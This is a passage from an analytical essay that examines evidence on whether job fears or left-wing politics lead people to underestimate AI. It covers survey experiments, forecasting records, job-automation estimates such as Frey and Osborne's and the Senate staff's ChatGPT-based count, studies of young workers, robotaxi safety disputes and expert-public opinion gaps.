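Three of Meikle's experiments tested whether people resist unwelcome conclusions. In one, 802 participants chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about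 chimpanzees. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the calculated result averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees.

People seem to have been a little less willing to accept that machines would overtake their own species, but the difference was only a quarter of a point. There is also a reason for it other than pride. It is easier to believe that a machine can outsmart a chimpanzee than a person, even for somebody who carelessly chose the same numbers for both.

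The other two experiments involved unemployment. In one, 639 people rated four forecasts about technology, including one that by 2060 machines would be able to do most tasks that humans do today. Some participants read only this forecast, while others also read that the change would free people to pursue their passions or that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement across the four forecasts was 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

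In the other, 909 people each rated one forecast. Some read that machines would help people do essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, and others read that machines would replace people and bring widespread unemployment and poverty. Average agreement was 4.09 with the hopeful forecast and 3.48 with the bleak one.

Meikle came closest to testing whether fear of job losses lowers belief in AI's capability in these two experiments. But participants who accepted that machines would do most tasks could still reject an unpleasant forecast because they doubted that mass unemployment would follow. Many economists have taken that view of earlier machines. With separate questions about capability and unemployment, Meikle could have told whether the unpleasant ending changed people's view of the machines or only of the economy. He also did not compare participants by party or occupation.

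Meikle and Bonner later published a version of this research in a psychology journal as *Unaware and Unaccepting*. In the University of Kansas release, Meikle blames exponential growth and motivated reasoning. He says he doesn't mind a calculator beating him at arithmetic, but "if it's collecting my paycheck, there are going to be problems". But his experiments did not vary whether a participant's own pay was at risk.

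### What Americans think AI does well

Americans have become slightly more impressed by AI even as they have grown more pessimistic about jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in 2023 and 2026. Americans still rated AI below people on every repeated task, but the share who thought it did worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the change was towards the view that AI does about as well as people. The share who thought AI did better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

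Between those surveys, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years rose from 75% to 79%. If job fears strongly lowered people's opinion of AI's ability, that opinion should have fallen. The comparison is weak, because AI improved enormously over those three years and ratings might have risen much further without the fear. Gallup also does not report whether the people who became more worried were the ones who rated AI lower.

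Opinions about how well AI makes hiring recommendations hardly changed. Some respondents may say that AI does this worse than people when they mean that a machine should not decide who gets a job. Others may be judging a free chatbot rather than an expensive agent that works for hours.

Many people know little about the newest systems, although 70% of Americans described themselves as at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, according to Gallup. In the three-country experiment with political speeches, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that people's factual knowledge of AI was limited. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who tried generative AI came to like it better, which suggests that some of their earlier coolness came from unfamiliarity. The researchers did not test whether participants also became better at judging what AI could do.

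Using AI also changed the participants' views on social policy, so a link between someone's politics and their opinion of AI does not prove that the politics came first.

### Who misjudged recent progress

People with no particular attachment to labour politics also underestimated AI progress, which suggests that labour politics is not the main reason for underrating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

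Forecasting errors were large in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions worth $1 million each, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

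Hostility to AI cannot explain Todd's errors, because he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. He also says he failed to appreciate how steady exponential progress affects test scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. This is close to Meikle's explanation, although Todd is relying on his memory of how he reasoned.

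Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally on 38 questions they had answered in 2022. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result does not contradict Todd's ranking on AI.

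Although the error was shared, labour critics may still have been further off than other forecasters. If forecasters in general were 20 points too low and labour critics were 30 points too low, politics might account for the extra ten. Todd grouped people by expertise, so his scores cannot show whether there was such a gap. Company leaders may have been optimistic because they wanted their products to succeed, or because they had seen unreleased models that outsiders had not.

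Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who doubted in 2025 that AI would soon cause mass unemployment have therefore been right so far, and they could have doubted it while thinking highly of the technology.

### How far the charge holds, and how to test it

The evidence supports the view that people judge AI partly by how they feel about it, and that they resist forecasts of unpleasant outcomes. It does not show that labour politics or fear for one's own job causes either response. The critics have a stronger case when they say that many people underrated AI, but AI researchers did too. Motivated denial is a plausible explanation for some writers' views, but it is unproven as an explanation of what a movement believes.

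The rival explanations make different predictions, so a single large experiment could compare them.

| Explanation | Who should underrate AI most | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Solution aversion | Opponents of the remedy that comes with the forecast | A remedy they like |
| Fear for one's job | People whose work AI could take over | Protection for their pay |
| Dislike of AI | Critics in any occupation | Describing the results without mentioning AI |
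| Exponential growth bias | Almost everyone | Working through the growth for them |
| Lack of experience | People who have not used current models | A few hours with one on a hard task |

The researchers would first record each person's politics, job and experience with AI. Every participant would then read the same facts about a new model's past results. The researchers would randomly tell some participants that employers had promised to protect workers' pay, and others that employers had made no promise. They would separately vary the remedy, presenting a tax-funded basic income to some and a market-based scheme to others. Participants would then predict the model's scores on tests not yet run, with a cash prize for accuracy. They would also mark identical pieces of work labelled as human or AI.

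The charge that job fears lead the left to underestimate AI would hold up if left-wing participants predicted lower AI scores than others with similar experience, if the actual scores were higher than they predicted, and if their predictions rose when their pay was safe. If participants of all political views made equally low predictions, and a few hours with a current model corrected them, the problem would be unfamiliarity with AI.

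Such a study would have to be large, because testing whether an effect differs between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample. Meikle needed about 800 people to detect a quarter-point difference, so testing whether that difference is a quarter point larger in one political group than in another would take roughly 3,200.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a survey experiment registered in June, has part of this design. Its researchers planned to randomly assign participants to one of three videos and to different information about capital. The main outcomes they listed include expectations about the labour market, support for redistribution and regulation, and whether participants sign up to learn new skills, but not a rating of what AI can do, which is the measurement most needed to resolve the dispute.

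## How disputes over jobs affect what experts study and say

Campaigners and journalists want experts to tell them how many jobs AI will destroy, and regulators want grounds for action that a court will accept. These demands can influence which questions researchers study and how their answers reach the public, as they have in disputes over job-loss totals, the hiring of young workers and driverless taxis.

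### How 47% "at risk" became a forecast

In 2013 the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. Using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. They marked an occupation 1 if they were confident computers could do all its tasks, and 0 if they were confident computers could not.

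Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET ratings of skills they thought were hard for computers, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used a statistical program to work out how these ratings related to the 70 labels, and from that relationship estimated the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. They called a probability above 70% high risk, and 47% of American employees worked in occupations above that line.

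The 47% is therefore the share of workers whose jobs score above a cut-off. A cashier (97%) and a lorry driver (79%) each count as one job at risk, and a nurse (1%) counts as none. The probabilities estimate what machines could do, so the figure is closer to a measure of task exposure than of displacement. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and political resistance. But they wrote that the jobs at risk could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

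Journalists tended to drop the qualification, and many reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within 20 years. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator that let British readers type in their job and see its risk of automation as a percentage. Frey and Osborne explained in 2018 that they had estimated how far automation could go and had not predicted an employment apocalypse. Their complaint was fair, but the phrase "at risk", combined with a time period, was easy to misread as a forecast.

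In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues repeated Frey and Osborne's exercise for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Frey and Osborne had estimated a 98% chance that computers could do a bookkeeping clerk's job, but in the survey only about a quarter of those clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. With the same 70% threshold, Arntz and her colleagues put 9% of American jobs at high risk. Their figure attracted much less attention than Frey and Osborne's 47%.

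### A chatbot's count of 97 million jobs

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The staff, who worked for Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior member on the Democratic side, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, or nearly two-thirds of the total. They disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to produce the estimate.

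The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether machines of any kind could automate each task within ten years not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation, and added up the results across occupations.

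Suppose the four answers are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An occupation has three core tasks, which the model rates 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and two supplemental tasks, which it rates 1 and 0. Core tasks count double, so they earn 4 points out of 6. The supplemental tasks earn 1 out of 2, which makes the total score 5/8, or 62.5%. If 100,000 people have this job, the method counts 62,500 as displaced. Some of that total comes from a task that still needs a person to supervise the machine.

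This calculation leaves out employers' costs, the law and any growth in demand. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff cited a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues as a model for their ratings. Those researchers assessed whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and compared GPT-4's ratings with human ones. The Senate staff wanted a ten-year forecast that also covered robots, and they describe no comparison with human ratings.

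The staff's figures are shares of jobs lost, while Frey and Osborne's are probabilities, so the two columns below measure different things. Even so, the occupations rank very differently in the two.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne: chance that computers could do the job | Senate staff: jobs replaced in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 97% | 59% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 64% |
| Heavy lorry drivers | 79% | 47% |
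| General and operations managers | 16% | 47% |
| Software developers | 4% | 54% |
| Registered nurses | 1% | 40% |

For software developers, the rise probably reflects real progress in AI since 2013. It is harder to see why machines would replace 1.3 million nurses by 2035.

The staff also presented a Goldman Sachs estimate of exposure as a forecast of job losses. They wrote that the bank had forecast that 300 million full-time jobs worldwide could disappear, but it had written that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

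Reporters told readers where the Senate number came from, unlike many people who repeated the 47% figure. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the analysis "ChatGPT-based" near the top, and The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* effectively did too. The Senate staff wrote that nobody knows what will happen, that their analysis had all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it represented "one potential future". But the report's title and the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, both led with nearly 100 million jobs.

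Sanders's staff described ChatGPT as a program that generates text by predicting the most likely next words, then relied on it to forecast the labour market. So people on the left can overrate AI as well as underrate it. Their report also proposed a 32-hour week on full pay, a tax on robots and a ban on companies buying back their own shares. Sanders had wanted several of these measures before ChatGPT existed, and none of them depends on the 97 million figure. Including that figure in the same report gives opponents of the measures a reason to dismiss everything the staff wrote about AI, including better evidence about particular companies.

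### The dispute over young workers

Researchers have better data on young workers, but commentators still draw opposite conclusions from it. The main American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In the August 2026 update, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three.

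Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026, the exposed group had shrunk by 11% to about 51, while the other group had grown by 10% to about 47. If the exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would have reached almost 63, and 51 is 19% less than that.

The total fell only from 100 to 98, because growth in one group offset most of the decline in the other. Some young people who could not get a job in an exposed occupation presumably took a different one, which would widen the gap by shrinking one group and enlarging the other. If five of the 47 had done so, the groups would have stood at 56 and 42 without those moves, and the gap would have almost disappeared. AI might still have pushed those five into work they wanted less. But the 19% does not measure the share of young people whom AI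 has put out of work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employers were hiring fewer young people, but were not losing or dismissing existing staff at a higher rate. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. The gap was much smaller or absent among workers over 25.

Several findings point towards AI as a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and it does not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms.

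Other findings weaken the case. The most exposed fifth of occupations had a shortfall of 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but this halved to nine when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates mostly go into exposed jobs, and employers might hire fewer recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI if, for example, the pandemic damaged their education. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect. The true effect therefore plausibly lies between nine and 18 points.

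Part of the decline began before ChatGPT. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well for young workers during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have lost against other occupations since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data but about two in a large census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers describe their results as facts about employment and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

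Canadian researchers have been more doubtful that AI is responsible. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that it explained the fall in youth hiring, as CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is hard to explain by AI alone, though AI could still have had an extra effect in a few occupations. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure. Most workers are over 25, so these totals could hide a problem among the young.

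Two other Canadian sources suggest why the cause is hard to identify. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations because unemployed people had more trouble getting hired, while existing workers lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as those in other occupations. This matches the American pattern, but the bank measured the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. *The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian economic research centre CSLS, points to rapid growth in the number of temporary residents, who competed with young people for the same jobs.

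French evidence is more about expectations. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France in early 2026, which expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Managers know their own plans but may change them, and a survey like this does not show whom they will stop hiring. The statistics office INSEE (2026) reported that employment in computer programming was falling in both France and the United States while the industry's output rose, and expected this to affect young entrants. The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that existing studies could not establish AI's total effect, although employment of young workers appeared to be slowing.

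Writers on both sides have simplified the Stanford results. When the first version appeared in 2025, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that young workers in highly exposed jobs had "experienced a 13 percent decline in employment". The 13% was a decline relative to employment elsewhere. If employment had stayed flat in exposed jobs and risen 15% elsewhere, the researchers would also have found a 13% relative decline, even though employment had not fallen in either group.

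A year later, *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), by the payroll news publisher GPA, presented the updated study as reassuring. Total employment had grown, as GPA reported. But ADP's records cover people who have jobs, so they cannot measure unemployment, and the headline left out the group with the clearest problem. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to prevent this in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), where the full title also mentions the 19% gap.

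Comparing the original 13% with the latest 19% also exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, because the researchers used to adjust for changes at each firm and now emphasise a simpler comparison. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

### Robotaxis

The dispute over driverless vehicles is partly about drivers' jobs, but both sides argue mainly about safety. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, presents its service as a way to prevent injuries. In a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% estimate has a wide margin of error, from 39% to 99%. The insurer Swiss Re, working with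 Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

The Teamsters, the main American union for lorry and delivery drivers, want laws requiring a trained person in automated vehicles. In 2023 they backed a California bill to require one in driverless lorries weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. It passed by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that state regulators already had the power to make safety rules. He asked the state's labour agency to look separately at the effect on jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, the California labour leader, accused officials of trading safety and jobs for corporate profits. In 2025 the Teamsters supported a similar requirement for robotaxis in Boston.

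Waymo's researchers compared self-driving cars with cars that people drive. The Teamsters want a person inside the self-driving car, and Waymo's figures do not directly show whether that would make it safer. Such a person might prevent some crashes, but people who watch a machine for hours also lose concentration. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

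Requiring an operator in each car would also remove much of the commercial reason for robotaxis. If the operator costs $25 an hour and the car makes two trips an hour, each trip costs $12.50 more. The rule would therefore protect jobs and give Waymo a reason to oppose it, whether or not it prevented crashes.

American law encourages both sides to concentrate on safety. California law requires the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to ensure that autonomous vehicles operate safely. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department has no power to suspend a company because taxi drivers are losing income. Legislators could grant that power, but it might not survive in court. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2008 that protecting one group from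 competition, for its own sake, is not a legitimate reason for a law. Some other appeals courts disagree.

Governments occasionally protect drivers openly. In 2018 New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. But it is still easier to argue for protection on safety grounds, as a dispute over American freight trains showed. In 2016 federal railway regulators proposed a minimum crew of two, which the unions wanted, while admitting that they had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were less safe. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2019 and the Biden administration adopted a version of it in 2024. The policy changed with the party in power much more than with new evidence about crashes.

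The Teamsters may still be sincere about safety, since their members share the roads with these vehicles, and Waymo's crash figures may be accurate even though the company has an interest in cutting labour costs. But a city council that hears only about crashes may never discuss what, if anything, it owes to people who drive for a living.

### Sarewitz on fighting about values through science

The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz described this kind of dispute in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). Several scientific disciplines may study the same complex problem, and each can produce sound findings that favour a different policy. In the argument over genetically modified maize, for example, plant geneticists tended to emphasise control over individual genes, while ecologists emphasised what might happen once the plants spread. Both groups were doing real science,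 so each political side could find experts to support it. Further research gave both sides more material and often increased the uncertainty.

Sarewitz thought that politics and science both suffer when politicians claim that the science compels their decisions instead of defending their values. The public then comes to see scientists as hired advocates. He wanted people to argue about values first and then use research to pursue the goal they agreed on.

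Even if a perfect study found that Waymo's cars prevented nine in ten deaths, drivers would still lose work, and the Teamsters would still have a reason to object. A council that followed Sarewitz's argument would first decide whether displaced drivers deserve compensation, retraining or a slower introduction of robotaxis. It could then use crash data to decide which vehicles are fit for the road.

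His argument has limits here. Pedestrians need to know how likely a robotaxi is to hit them, whatever anybody thinks about drivers' wages, and Waymo's results are relevant even if they don't persuade any union. If the cars are as safe as the company reports, a long delay to protect jobs would also lead to more deaths, and a council should know roughly how many.

There is also evidence that experts' disagreements about AI and jobs are not mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme about technology. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about jobs by different speakers and looked for where each pair diverged. They counted only differences that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

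Forecasts made up 47.8% of these roots of disagreement, beliefs about cause and effect 37.8%, present facts 7.5% and values 6.7%. Optimists mostly reasoned from history, in which machines moved people into other work. Pessimists replied that this pattern will break because AI can do mental work too, or that a few people will take the gains. Evidence can eventually settle such disagreements, so research on them is more useful than Sarewitz's argument would suggest.

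Some pairs also disagreed about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains would spread and the losses correct themselves. They also disagreed about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help for the people it harms.

The podcast's guests are mostly scientists, executives and investors, and a Teamster might have brought different values. Values can also influence forecasts. Someone who hopes for automation may find the reassuring history more convincing, and the method would record this as a disagreement about the future. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts may become conflicts of identity, which are much harder to resolve.

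### Where AI researchers work

Experts' views on AI may also vary with where they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Transformer that those most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved to companies, partly because research now needs so much computing power. Kagan-Kans concluded that the researchers left in universities must be more sceptical, and that people who listen to academics but not to industry hear only the sceptics.

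Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Their figures don't cover what the graduates believed, and Kagan-Kans relied on interviews for the claim about belief.

Opinions in industry and universities could differ widely just because optimists and sceptics about AI choose different jobs. If a field had 50 optimists and 50 sceptics, and 40 of the optimists and 20 of the sceptics took jobs in industry while the rest worked in universities, two-thirds of industry researchers would be optimists, compared with a quarter of those in universities. The same difference could also arise if people chose jobs without regard to their opinions and then came to share their colleagues' views. Company researchers see unreleased models and often own shares, and either could make them more optimistic. Separating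 these explanations would require surveying doctoral students before they take jobs and again some years later.

Many individuals do not fit the pattern. Yann LeCun was working at Meta when he expressed doubts about language models, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. If sceptics are indeed the majority in universities, the most likely causes are computing power and pay, which have little to do with labour politics.

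The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Transformer that academics also have less influence because peer review takes so long that their papers are out of date when they appear. Research on jobs partly avoids this problem because economists circulate working papers. The Stanford team, for example, published results in August 2026 from payroll records that ran to June. But this means a number can become famous before reviewers have examined it. Frey and Osborne's article did not appear in a journal until 2017.

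Research on jobs also depends on AI companies. The Stanford team's main measure of exposure came from a study that OpenAI researchers helped write, and their evidence on automation came from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The results did not favour either company in any obvious way, and the team found similar patterns with five other exposure measures. Still, academics can study how people use a chatbot only if its owner releases the data, so companies partly control which questions outsiders can answer.

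### Experts and the public

A Pew Research Center report published in April 2025 compared the views of AI experts and the American public. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
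| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for lorry drivers | 62% | 33% |

Experts and the public differ less about jobs than about AI's general effect, and for lorry drivers the gap reverses. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect those jobs to shrink, which put them closer to the Teamsters' view than the average American was.

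Public ignorance is at most part of the reason for the gap. Pew's experts know how AI systems work, but most are not labour economists, and knowing what a model can do does not tell them whether employers will hire fewer people. They also chose careers in AI and stand to gain from its success. In the same survey, 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and both groups may have been right about themselves.

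Pew also provides some of the missing evidence on sorting. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This large gap in trust does not show that the two groups disagree about how capable AI is or will become.

### Has the argument about jobs crowded out other work?

Disputes over jobs could take experts' time and money away from other research, or make some experts reluctant to speak. The evidence is a few individual cases, so any wider effect is an inference. Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for big technology companies. In 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about practical uses of AI, said he would post less on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there had become so fraught. But people on Bluesky object to AI for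 many reasons besides jobs, and Mollick continued to publish elsewhere.

Arguments about work have produced some of the best measurement. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, so it has improved knowledge of both what AI can do and how it might affect jobs. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate prompted Arntz and her colleagues to examine what individual workers do, much as the Technocrats' exaggerated claims led critics to consult census returns in the 1930s. Attention to the first Stanford paper resulted in several competing studies, and the Stanford team now updates its main results monthly on a public dashboard.

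Politicians have asked for better data too. Alongside their 97 million estimate, Sanders's staff proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by automation. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report AI-related job losses to the government. Such reports would be useful but imperfect. The French Treasury notes, as Altman has, that companies sometimes engage in AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons. An employer that fears bad publicity could instead leave AI out of its report. The reports would also not count the young people whom a company never hired.

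Robotaxis are the most plausible case of safety research crowding out research on jobs, because regulators collect data on the subjects they have power over. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, which gives outside researchers data to compare with Waymo's own figures. No equivalent federal rule covers the earnings of taxi and ride-hailing drivers in cities with robotaxis. A researcher could test whether the safety argument has displaced the economic one by counting studies of crashes and of drivers' earnings before and after robotaxis arrived. The results could then be compared with those for an industry such as the ports, where unions bargain over automation openly as a question of jobs.
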